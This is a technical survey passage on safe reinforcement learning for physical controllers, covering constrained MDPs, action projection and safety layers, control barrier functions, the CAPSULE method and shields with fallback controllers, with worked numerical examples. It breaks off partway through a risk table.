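# Safe reinforcement learning that separates reward optimisation from constraint satisfaction: perturbation, projection and shielding, and when they fail

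## What is being separated: reward, cost limits and the correction step

Safe reinforcement learning means training a controller by trial and error while keeping it within safety limits. The controller might steer a car, move a robot arm or make a humanoid robot walk. The behaviour that scores best on the task often fails to stay clear of walls and people. Some methods train a single policy both to do the task and to respect the limits. In others, one component pursues only the task and a second corrects its actions to keep them within the limits.

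### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state (for a car, its position and speed), chooses an action (such as braking), receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. A Markov decision process describes this loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

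The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards to come. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and 𝔼 stands for an average over the ways a run can turn out. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

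Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, estimate which small change to the weights would raise the return fastest, and make that change. They need no model of the environment. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gradient depends only on sampled runs and on how the probability of each chosen action varies with the weights. Each update makes actions that turned out well more likely. Many algorithms add a critic, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows an action, which makes the training signal less noisy. These methods do not guarantee safety. They also depend on exploration, because an agent has to try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is better, and some unfamiliar actions cause collisions.

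### Limits on a total and limits on every state

The most common way to add safety is to give the agent a second signal. Besides the reward r, each step carries a cost c, for instance 1 whenever a robot stands in a hazardous zone and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) asks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost is at most d:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

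A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) reports that many benchmark tasks set the limit on the undiscounted total cost over an episode. The algorithm may use the discounted total instead, and the limit must then be rescaled to match. For example, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows a steady cost of 0.025 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that steady cost adds up to only about 2.5, so an algorithm that kept the limit at 25 would be ten times too lax.

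A total-cost limit applies to the average over episodes, so nine episodes with no cost and a tenth with a cost of 100 satisfy a limit of 10. That may be acceptable for energy use or gearbox wear, but not for collisions with pedestrians. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to CMDPs for this reason in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They instead use a per-state limit, which requires the agent to stay out of a defined set of states, the failure set, at every step with probability 1.

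Other formulations lie between these two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven in common use, which differ mainly in whether the limit covers a sum or each step, and whether it must hold on average or with certainty. They are linked, because the probability of ever entering a forbidden state is no greater than the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states. A CMDP that caps that expected number at 0.01 therefore guarantees that the probability of failure is at most 1% per episode. Setting the cap to zero gives the never-fail requirement of Oh and colleagues. The choice between a per-state limit and a budget still matters for design, because a component that inspects one action at a time can enforce a per-state limit directly, whereas a budget applies to the whole episode.

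### Why safety needs look-ahead

A car travels at 10 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 100/10 = 10 m. If the wall is 8 m ahead, the car will hit it at about 4.5 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment. A component that checks only whether a limit is already broken would detect no problem at 8 m, because the car has not yet hit anything.

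Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a similar example of a car and a pedestrian. They call a state "irrecoverable" if it is not yet a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does. They also note that the agent needs to look ahead no further than the time the car takes to stop, which is two seconds here. Irrecoverable states can occur even in simple systems. In an experiment by Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a point on a line had to stay within one unit of the origin, with its acceleration capped at 1. They drew starting positions and velocities at random between −1 and 1, so every start satisfied the position limit, but 350 of the 4,096 starts were already irrecoverable.

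Control theorists deal with this by reasoning about sets of states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as safe if all its states are permitted and, from each of them, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside the set. Many sets meet this definition, including the very small set of states in which the car is parked. "The safe set" usually means the largest one, which contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. For the car, it consists of all combinations of speed v and distance to the wall x with x ≥ v²/10.

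In a given state, the safe action set contains the actions after which every possible next state is still in the safe set. Suppose the car's controller updates ten times a second and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, every available action is safe, including full acceleration. At the same speed but 10.5 m away, the car must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder. At 10 m, only full braking is safe, and at 8 m the set is empty. The car therefore runs out of safe actions well before it hits the wall, and a good correction has to act in the short stretch before that, where only some actions are safe.

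### The two-part design and its attractions

In the common design, a policy trained only for reward proposes an action based on the current state. A correction step leaves the action unchanged if it passes a safety check and alters it otherwise. The system then executes the resulting action, which leads to the next state and reward. Engineers call a component that makes this correction at run time a safety filter. Wang and colleagues divide it into a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that tests each proposed action, and an intervention rule that determines what to execute when an action fails the test.

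One attraction of this separation is that existing algorithms can still be used. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy and a separate recovery policy, and can use off-the-shelf reinforcement learning for both. Schoellig and colleagues put a filter around an ordinary learning agent that had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within a stretch of track. The agent stayed within the boundary and reached high returns in fewer interactions than the same agent without a filter. This is only one toy system, but it shows that a filter need not slow learning.

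A correction that depends only on the physics and the limits can also work for many tasks. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) trained a task policy and a safety critic side by side but stored their experience separately, so that an engineer can later replace the task policy and keep the critic. A robot that had learned to fetch could then learn to sweep without relearning how to avoid walls.

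The third attraction is the absence of a penalty weight. The obvious alternative to a correction is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, and the trouble is choosing the multiple. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual experience: a small weight lets violations through, and a large one makes the policy timid. (The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight automatically during training.) The choice is not always guesswork, though. Thomas and colleagues derived how large a penalty must be for an optimal policy never to choose an unsafe action in a deterministic environment. If a violation brings a reward of −C at every step from then on, it suffices that

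$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where H is the greatest number of steps by which a violation can lag behind the moment it became unavoidable. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives about 0.11 when H is 10 and about 151 when H is 500. The right penalty thus depends steeply on how early the system's fate is sealed, which is information about the dynamics that the designer may not have. A correction does not escape that need altogether, since somebody still has to compute or learn the safe action set. It moves the knowledge out of the reward and into a component that engineers can test separately.

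### Where a correction can act

The most direct correction changes the action after the policy has chosen it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Action projection finds the safe action nearest to the proposed one, and action replacement substitutes some other safe action, perhaps from a failsafe controller. If the policy proposes coasting when the car is 10.5 m from the wall, projection brakes at about 2.5 m/s², while an emergency-stop controller brakes at 5 m/s².

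A correction can instead remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so that it picks only from the safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues call this masking. Masking is easy when there are a dozen discrete actions and the unsafe ones can be removed from a list, but harder when actions are continuous quantities such as torque.

A second learned policy can also make the correction. The filter of Zhang and colleagues is a neural network that takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a perturbation to add to that action. Thananjeyan and colleagues let a recovery policy take over entirely when a critic predicts too high a risk. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each safe step and a large negative reward for leaving the region it treats as safe. Learning the correction removes the need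 for a hand-made model or an optimisation at every step, but it also removes the formal guarantee.

The last place to apply the correction is the policy update, during training. One step changes the network's weights to increase reward, and a second moves them back towards policies whose estimated cost is within the limit. The trained policy can then run without a filter on its actions. This approach suits a limit on total cost, because the expected total depends on the whole policy rather than on any single action, but it does not protect against individual bad actions.

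### Three ways to fail

A correction can fail in three ways. The agent may violate the limit even though a valid correction existed (a broken limit). There may be no valid correction. Or the agent may respect the limit but get less reward than it safely could have (a needless loss). Needless loss is measured against the best policy that respects the limit, not the best policy overall, because the limit itself can reduce reward. For example, a car that must not hit a wall takes longer to reach the other side than one that may, and that delay comes from the limit rather than the correction.

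Zhang and colleagues trained a reward policy through a flawed filter that broke the limit at one setting and gave up reward needlessly at another. In their task, a point moves along a line and the reward pulls it outwards, past a boundary. The filter's internal model assumed that the point could change its velocity at will, although its acceleration was limited. A separate setting controlled how fast the point might approach the boundary, and changing it did not correct the model. At a loose setting, the agent crossed the boundary in every episode that could have been safe. At a strict setting, it stayed inside in 99.95 per cent of those episodes, but its average return was −241, compared with −219 for the best safe controller, which was worked out analytically.

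When no valid correction exists, better filtering at that moment cannot help. Projection is undefined because the set of safe actions is empty. An agent with a perfect filter and a correct model never reaches this point if it starts inside the safe set. Agents get there through a bad start, an outside disturbance or an earlier mistake. Learned recovery cannot overcome physical limits either. In the experiments of *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), agents with learned recovery policies stayed trapped once the forces pulling them in were stronger than their actuators. With the same layout and weaker forces, they did not fail in this way. When no correction is available, the agent can only minimise the harm, as the car does by hitting the wall at 4.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

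Telling these two failures apart is hard outside toy problems. When Zhang and colleagues pushed a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep out of a protected area, their filter raised the share of safe episodes from about 22 to 85 per cent. Some of the remaining 15 per cent may have been impossible to keep safe from the start. Nobody knows how many, because the robot has 29 joints and its safe set can't be computed.

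Reward can be lost needlessly for several reasons. One is that the safety test is cautious. Krasowski and colleagues note that a verifier may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one, so it can generally certify only some of the safe actions. Another is that the nearest safe action changes the proposed action least now but may be a poor move for the task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) gives an example in which a filtered controller should steer to the origin from anywhere in a disk. It never leaves the disk, but from a whole region of starting points it gets stuck at the edge, because its outward push and the filter's inward push balance. Training the controller with the filter in place removed this stopping point. Oh and colleagues have proved that, with a perfect filter, separation need not reduce reward in the long run.

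## Projecting each action onto a safe set

Action projection replaces an unsafe proposed action with the nearest safe one. The argument for this is that the reward policy has been trained to choose actions that earn reward, while the correction step has no information about the task beyond the proposal, so it should preserve as much of the proposal as safety allows. Suppose a robot arm is about to swing towards a shelf too fast while closing its gripper. Projection slows the swing but lets the gripper close, because the gripper has no bearing on the collision. An emergency stop would abandon both movements. Projection also leaves every safe proposal unchanged, since the nearest safe action is then the proposal itself. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call this kind of correction minimally invasive.

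Let μ(s) be the action that the reward policy proposes in state s. Let c_i(s, a) be the value that the i-th safety signal, such as a temperature, will take after action a, and let C_i be its limit. With K signals, the projection problem is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a-\mu(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s,a)\le C_i,\quad i=1,\dots,K$$

The factor of one half only simplifies the algebra. Plain squared distance penalises a one-unit change equally in every component, which is arbitrary when one component is a steering angle and another a force. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted distance, so an engineer can penalise changes to some components more than others. Whatever the weights, the distance still doesn't measure reward, and Zhang and colleagues object that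 the nearest action now may lead to a lower return later.

### A safety layer learned from random actions

*OptLayer* (2017) put a numerical optimiser at the end of a policy network to return the action closest to the network's output that met all the constraints. Engineers had to write the constraints for the robot arm by hand. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues learned the constraints from data and, under one simplifying assumption, replaced the optimiser with a short formula.

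They had in mind physical systems such as the cooling plant of a data centre, where each temperature and pressure must stay below a limit at every step. Their model predicts the next reading of each signal as a linear function of the action:

$$c_i(s,a)\approx \bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top a$$

Here c̄_i(s) is the signal's current reading. A small neural network computes the sensitivity vector g_i(s) from the state, and this vector gives how much each component of the action will raise the signal over one step. The sensitivity can depend on the state in a complicated way, but in any given state the effect of the action is linear.

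To collect data, Dalal and colleagues placed the agent at a random location and let it take random actions, for 1,000 episodes per task. They then trained the network to predict each next reading, and one layer of ten hidden units was enough. The data need not come from a particular policy, so a plant could use old logs that mix human and software control, but the actions need to vary. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted better on held-out data but made a worse safety layer.

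With a linear model, the projection problem becomes a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. If at most one constraint is active at the solution (holds with exact equality, so that it limits the action), the answer is

$$\lambda_i=\left[\frac{g_i^\top\mu+\bar c_i-C_i}{g_i^\top g_i}\right]^+,\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda_{i^*}\,g_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i\lambda_i$$

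The numerator is the model's prediction of how far the proposed action would exceed the limit. The superscript + turns negative values into zero, so a proposal within the limit is left unchanged. The multiplier λ sets how far the action moves in the direction opposite to the sensitivity, which is the direction that lowers the signal fastest.

If the proposed action is (1.0, 0.5), the sensitivity is (2, 1), the current reading is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, the model predicts a next reading of 0.5 + 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.0, which is 1.5 too high. The squared length of the sensitivity is 4 + 1 = 5, so the multiplier is 1.5/5 = 0.3. The corrected action is (1.0, 0.5) − 0.3 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2). Its predicted reading is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.5, which is the limit. The first component changes twice as much as the second because it affects the signal twice as strongly.

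Dalal and colleagues had first tried a general network that took both state and action as inputs. It also made unsafe actions safe, but each correction required running gradient descent, which was slow, could stop at a local optimum and needed a penalty weight for every constraint. The linear formula needs only a few multiplications, and it is differentiable almost everywhere, so the training signal can pass through it to the policy.

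They attached the layer to DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm whose policy network outputs a single action rather than a set of probabilities. In two of their four simulated tasks, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, it fired the thrusters of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. Touching a boundary ended the episode. With the layer, the agent never broke a limit in any of ten runs on any task. They also tried penalising the agent for coming near the boundary instead, but a substantial share of episodes still ended in violations at all six widths of penalty zone, and the best width differed from task to task. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target.

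These results depend on some favourable choices. The zero count covers only the training of the policy, and nothing protected the agent during the 1,000 random episodes. Dalal and colleagues reply that a real plant would have a cautious backup controller for such moments. They also set each limit slightly inside the true boundary, because a one-step model cannot account for momentum. For example, the ball had to stay between 0.1 and 0.9, although the walls were at 0 and 1. The design of the tasks also partly explains the faster learning. In the spaceship tasks, the only reward was at the target and every collision ended the episode, so an agent that kept hitting walls rarely received a reward to learn from.

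### When several limits bind at once

The formula corrects for only one constraint. Suppose each component of the action must be at most 0.5 and the reward policy proposes (1, 1). Both constraints have a multiplier of 0.5. If the formula corrects for the first, it returns (0.5, 1), which still violates the second. The nearest safe action is (0.5, 0.5).

The rule for picking the constraint can also go wrong when only one limit matters, because the size of a multiplier depends on the units of its signal. Suppose the proposed action is 1 and the constraints are a ≤ 0.5 and 0.1a ≤ 0.08, which is the same as a ≤ 0.8. The multipliers are 0.5 and 2. The formula uses the larger multiplier and returns 0.8, which violates the first constraint. Picking the constraint with the largest λ times the length of g, which is the distance the action would have to move, avoids this mistake. In the tasks of Dalal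 and colleagues, every signal was a distance to a wall in the same units, so the two rules probably agreed.

They justified assuming a single active constraint by arguing that an agent avoiding obstacles usually has one nearest obstacle. Where this assumption fails, they suggested merging signals, for example by constraining only the distance to the nearer of two walls. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of tools for training driving agents, similarly uses a single combined cost, for which the formula solves the linear problem exactly. However, a merged signal bends sharply where the nearest hazard changes, so a linear model fits it less well there.

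Correcting an action for one constraint at a time can leave it violating another. It works for (1, 1) only because those two constraints are at right angles. Suppose instead that the constraints are a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ a₁, and the proposed action is (1, 2). Correcting for a₁ ≤ 0 gives (0, 2), and correcting that for a₂ ≤ a₁ gives (1, 1), which violates a₁ ≤ 0 again. The nearest action that satisfies both constraints is (0, 0).

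The general remedy is to solve the quadratic program with all its constraints together. The difficulty lies in finding out which constraints are active. Once that is known, they become equations. Stack their sensitivities as the rows of a matrix G, and their readings and limits as vectors c̄ and C. With plain distance, the solution that Mestres and colleagues give reduces to

$$\lambda=(GG^\top)^{-1}(G\mu+\bar c-C),\qquad a^*=\mu-G^\top\lambda$$

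With one row, this is the formula of Dalal and colleagues. With both rows of the (1, 1) example, it gives multipliers of 0.5 and 0.5 and the correct answer (0.5, 0.5). A guess about which constraints are active is right if no multiplier is negative and the resulting action satisfies every other constraint. The number of guesses grows combinatorially, so trying them all suits only small problems. Mestres and colleagues start from the previous step's active set, which is usually still correct, and call a solver when it is not.

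Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, apply the exhaustive method to a simulated quadrotor. Their filter adjusts three torques subject to five constraints, four that keep the drone from tilting more than 60 degrees and one that makes it lose rotational energy. At most three independent constraints can be active on three torques, which leaves 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 combinations to test. On a circular course not used in training, the drone's average sideways error was 4 cm with the joint correction and 35 cm with a version that applied the corrections in sequence. The energy step in the sequential version shrinks all the torques together, so it cut the drone's power when a large error required more.

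The same experiments show that the quadratic program can have a solution and still not keep the drone safe. The joint filter kept the roll angle within its limit on the training course. But when the drone started far from the course, it rolled to almost 100 degrees, even though the program had a solution at every step. One possible reason is that the program doesn't cap torque, so the motors may be unable to deliver the torque it selects.

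Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, which extended the safety layer to three agents that had to avoid one another, so several constraints were often active together. They gave each constraint a slack variable, which lets the solver exceed the limit but adds a penalty proportional to the excess. If the penalty per unit is higher than the largest Lagrange multiplier of the original problem, the solver uses no slack whenever a safe action exists, and the correction is the same as it would be without slack variables. In ordinary conditions, the layer prevented every collision both with and without slack.

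### Control barrier functions

The constraints so far apply to the next reading, which is too late for the car 8 m from the wall. A control barrier function builds the look-ahead into the constraint. This function, h, is zero or positive for states inside the set where the system should stay and negative for states outside it. For the car at distance x from the wall and speed v, a suitable choice is h = x − v²/10, the gap that would remain if it braked fully from that state. The general method, described by Ames and colleagues, is to choose an evasive manoeuvre and score each state by how close to failure the system would come if it carried out that manoeuvre.

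The function qualifies as a control barrier function if in every state some available action achieves

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha\,h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The full definition allows any increasing function of h that passes through zero.) The safety margin h may shrink, but never faster than in proportion to what is left of it. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. Control theorists call this property forward invariance. Ames and colleagues state the theorem for any controller that always satisfies the condition and whose output does not jump, given that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. Where h is negative, the condition requires it to rise, which drives the system back after a disturbance if an available action can achieve this.

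Earlier versions of the condition required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. The car would then have to brake fully at any distance, because anything gentler reduces the gap. The newer condition is much less restrictive. Ames and colleagues report that for a closed and bounded set it is necessary as well as sufficient, so if any controller can keep the system inside the set, h satisfies the condition for some suitable increasing function.

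For the car, differentiating h gives ḣ = −v(1 + a/5), where a is the acceleration. The condition then becomes an upper limit on acceleration, a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1). At 10 m/s it gives these limits:

| α (per second) | 12 m from the wall | 10.5 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake at 4 m/s² or harder | 4.75 m/s² or harder | 5 m/s² |
| 5 | no acceleration | 3.75 m/s² or harder | 5 m/s² |
| 10 | no restriction | 2.5 m/s² or harder | 5 m/s² |

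In every row, the filter requires full braking at 10 m, where the margin is zero. A small α makes the filter restrict the approach early and gently, while a large α leaves the reward policy unrestricted until close to the edge. Zhang and colleagues varied α in the flawed filter described earlier.

The condition fits into the projection because it is often linear in the action. Many machines are control-affine, meaning that the state changes at a rate F(s) + B(s)a. The barrier condition then reads

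$$\nabla h(s)^\top F(s)+\nabla h(s)^\top B(s)\,a\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s)$$

and the filter minimises the distance to the proposal subject to this inequality. With one barrier and no limits on the actuators, the answer is again the formula of Dalal and colleagues, with −B(s)ᵀ∇h(s) as the sensitivity. Several barriers, or actuator limits, call for the general quadratic program.

This works only if the action appears in the inequality. If h were the distance to the wall, its rate of change would be −v, which the current acceleration does not affect. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that robots with position or altitude limits commonly face this problem. High-order barriers solve it by placing a similar condition on higher derivatives of h. Ames and colleagues used one to make a simulated two-legged robot place its feet on stepping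 stones.

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps, and the stepwise version of the condition is

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

where α is now the fraction of the margin that one step may use up. The safety layer corresponds to α = 1 with h = C − c̄, since it lets the signal go all the way to the limit in one step. In the worked example the margin is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. With α = 0.5 the next reading may be at most 1.0, the multiplier rises to 0.4, and the corrected action becomes (0.2, 0.1) instead of (0.4, 0.2). But writing h = C − c̄ does not make it a valid barrier, because there may be states inside the limit from which no action satisfies the condition. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main challenge: using a barrier function is easy, and finding a valid one for a machine with limited actuators is hard.

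The filter works well when the barrier is known and the dynamics are simple. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a point that could choose any velocity to reach a goal among obstacles. An agent with a barrier filter in both training and use reached the goal in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 random layouts, compared with 51.4 per cent for an agent that never had one. They applied the continuous-time formula at discrete steps and proved that the resulting error in the guarantee vanishes as the steps get shorter.

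### CAPSULE: a margin for model error

Most machines are harder to predict than a point that moves at the commanded velocity. If the model is wrong, the projected action satisfies the inequality according to the model but may still break the limit. Robust versions of the barrier condition tighten it to allow for such errors. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty.

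They train the model before the agent starts learning, on a fixed set of one million recorded transitions, because earlier work had found that learning a control-affine model during policy training could be unstable. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the change in the state as f(s) + g(s)a and the standard deviation of the noise around that prediction as σ(s). Averaging the networks gives f̄, ḡ and σ̄, and the averaged prediction is still linear in the action. The ensemble's training loss was close to that of one without the linear restriction, so the restriction seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks.

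The filter then applies the barrier condition to a pessimistic version of the predicted next state:

$$h\big(s+\bar f(s)+\bar g(s)\,a-p_\delta\,\bar\sigma(s)\big)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s)-\varepsilon$$

The factor p_δ sets the confidence level, and ε is a slack variable. Suppose the model predicts a speed of 1.9 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, p_δ is 2, and the speed limit is 2 m/s. A cautious filter has to add the margin of 0.2 m/s to the prediction, which gives 2.1 m/s, so it slows the robot down. The printed formula subtracts the margin, which is cautious only where lower values of the state are less safe.

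The action that the robot carries out is the sum of the reward policy's proposal, a learned compensator's output, and the smallest further correction that satisfies the inequality. The compensator is a second network that learns to reproduce past corrections, so the quadratic program needs to correct less over time. The program minimises only its own correction to the sum of the proposal and the compensator's output, so the total change to the proposal may be larger than necessary.

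Two details weaken the guarantee. First, Narava and colleagues penalise slack in proportion to ε². This penalty is almost zero for small amounts of slack, so the filter can use some even when a safe action exists, contrary to what they state. If the smallest sufficient correction is 1 and the penalty is 1,000ε², the best solution corrects by about 0.999 and accepts a shortfall of about 0.001. The shortfall is harmless when the penalty is high, and the linear penalty used by Sheebaelhamd and colleagues avoids it altogether. The second weakness is potentially more serious. The margin uses the average of the noise levels that the networks predict, and ignores how much their predictions differ from one another. Such disagreement is the usual sign that a state is unlike the training data, so the margin may fail to widen where the model is least reliable.

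Narava and colleagues tested the method on the velocity tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated safety problems. Three robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit. The baselines were TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, which add an automatically weighted cost penalty to two common policy-gradient algorithms, and FOCOPS, which also optimises reward and expected cost in a single policy. The researchers set the baselines' cost limits to zero and trained each method five times, for one million steps per run.

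CAPSULE had fewer violations than the baselines on all three robots. On Hopper, TRPO-Lag earned more reward but broke the speed limit most often. On Walker, CAPSULE's return was competitive and its violations were far fewer, while TRPO-Lag again earned more by speeding. On HalfCheetah, where episodes do not end when the robot falls or speeds, every method accumulated many violations, including CAPSULE, and returns were roughly equal.

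The learning curves support the claim that CAPSULE commits fewer violations, but not that it provides the hard guarantee that motivates barrier functions. CAPSULE also had more data, because its model had learned from a million transitions before the million steps of training began. Narava and colleagues compared it only with methods that limit expected cost, not with another action filter or with their own filter without the uncertainty margin. The experiments therefore do not show whether the improvement came from the projection, the extra data or the margin.

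## Shields and fallback controllers that block or replace actions

A shield specifies the permitted actions in each state. Engineers compute it before training from a simplified model of the system. Unlike projection, a shield doesn't need a valid safety constraint or a meaningful distance between actions. No such distance exists when the choice is between opening a valve and closing it. A fallback controller is a policy that engineers already trust, such as braking to a stop, and it takes over when a proposed action fails a safety check.

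Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, argued that safety rules can be simple even when the task is complex. For a self-driving car, an engineer can write rules for lanes, red lights and speed limits, while the passenger's preference for a quick but smooth ride is easier to learn. An engineer can add a shield even after the policy has been trained. The rules can also refer to past actions, unlike a limit on the next sensor reading.

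### Computing a shield

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to use as little heating energy as possible. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The designer first writes an abstract model that includes only what matters for safety. For the water tank, this means the water level and the possible flows, but not the energy use, which the agent learns about itself. The model must cover everything the real tank can do, but it does not need to include the probability of each event.

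The designer then states the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The wear rule becomes "always, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it is also closed at the two steps after that". Software translates the requirement into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the relevant history (such as how long ago the valve last moved) and enters an error state when a rule is broken.

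Next, the software combines the model and the automaton into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses the valve position, and the environment chooses the flows within their ranges. The agent loses if the game reaches an error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states.

The software solves the game by working backwards, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with the set of error states and keeps adding states from which the environment can force the game into the set, whatever the agent does, until no more qualify. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the safe set of the abstract model. The shield permits an action if it leads to a winning state however the environment responds.

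The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws any water. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, but from 94 it can reach 100, which breaks the safety rule. The 93-litre limit follows from the flow rates and the wear rule, and the designer never specified it.

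Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then bring about a violation. In their game, the agent also wins if the real system does something that the model rules out, so the safety guarantee no longer applies in that case.

The same backward calculation can work for a continuous system if the designer divides its states into cells. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies it to a simulated aircraft controlled by throttle and angle of attack. The shield removes actions that would immediately break a limit or lead to cells from which the aircraft cannot stay within its limits. The guarantee covers the cells, so it applies to the aircraft only if the model accounts for every starting point within each cell. *Realizable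 Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for proving, before deployment, that a shield for a continuous system can produce a safe action in every state.

### Masking before the choice, replacement after it

A shield can mask unsafe actions or replace them. Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that do. Replacement works with any algorithm, but the shield has no information about the task and may choose a poor substitute.

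To reduce this problem, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if all of them are unsafe. They also considered giving the agent either a penalty for an unsafe proposal or the replacement action's reward. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because a penalty discourages unsafe proposals without ruling them out, and an agent that receives the replacement's reward has no reason to stop making them.

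In one experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while another agent circled the centre. The shield prevented every crash, but only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or that received penalties, settled on longer routes. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but those with a shield found it much sooner. The shields for the grids, the tank and a simple driving task each took about two seconds or less to compute, but these problems were small, and the calculation becomes much harder as the number of states grows.

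### Risk thresholds

In the game, an opponent can choose any possible event, however unlikely. That can leave the agent with no permitted action. A delivery drone, for example, can't rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. If the designer knows the probabilities, the shield can instead permit actions whose risk is low enough.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

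$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s')$$

The term p_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from the next state s′. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If there are none, it permits only the least risky action.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor that is three rows wide, with lava beside the third row. The row furthest from the lava is dry. On the two wet rows, each move has a probability of 0.1 of failing, and the robot then slides one row towards the lava instead. From either wet row, the safest policy is to head for the dry row. Let m be the risk under that policy from the middle row and e the risk from the row at the edge of the lava. From the middle row, the robot reaches the dry row with probability 0.9 and slides to the edge row with probability 0.1, so m = 0.1e. From the edge row, it slides into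 the lava with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches the middle row, so e = 0.1 + 0.9m. Solving these gives e ≈ 0.110 and m ≈ 0.011. The risk of each action follows:

| Row | Away from the lava | Along the corridor | Towards the lava |
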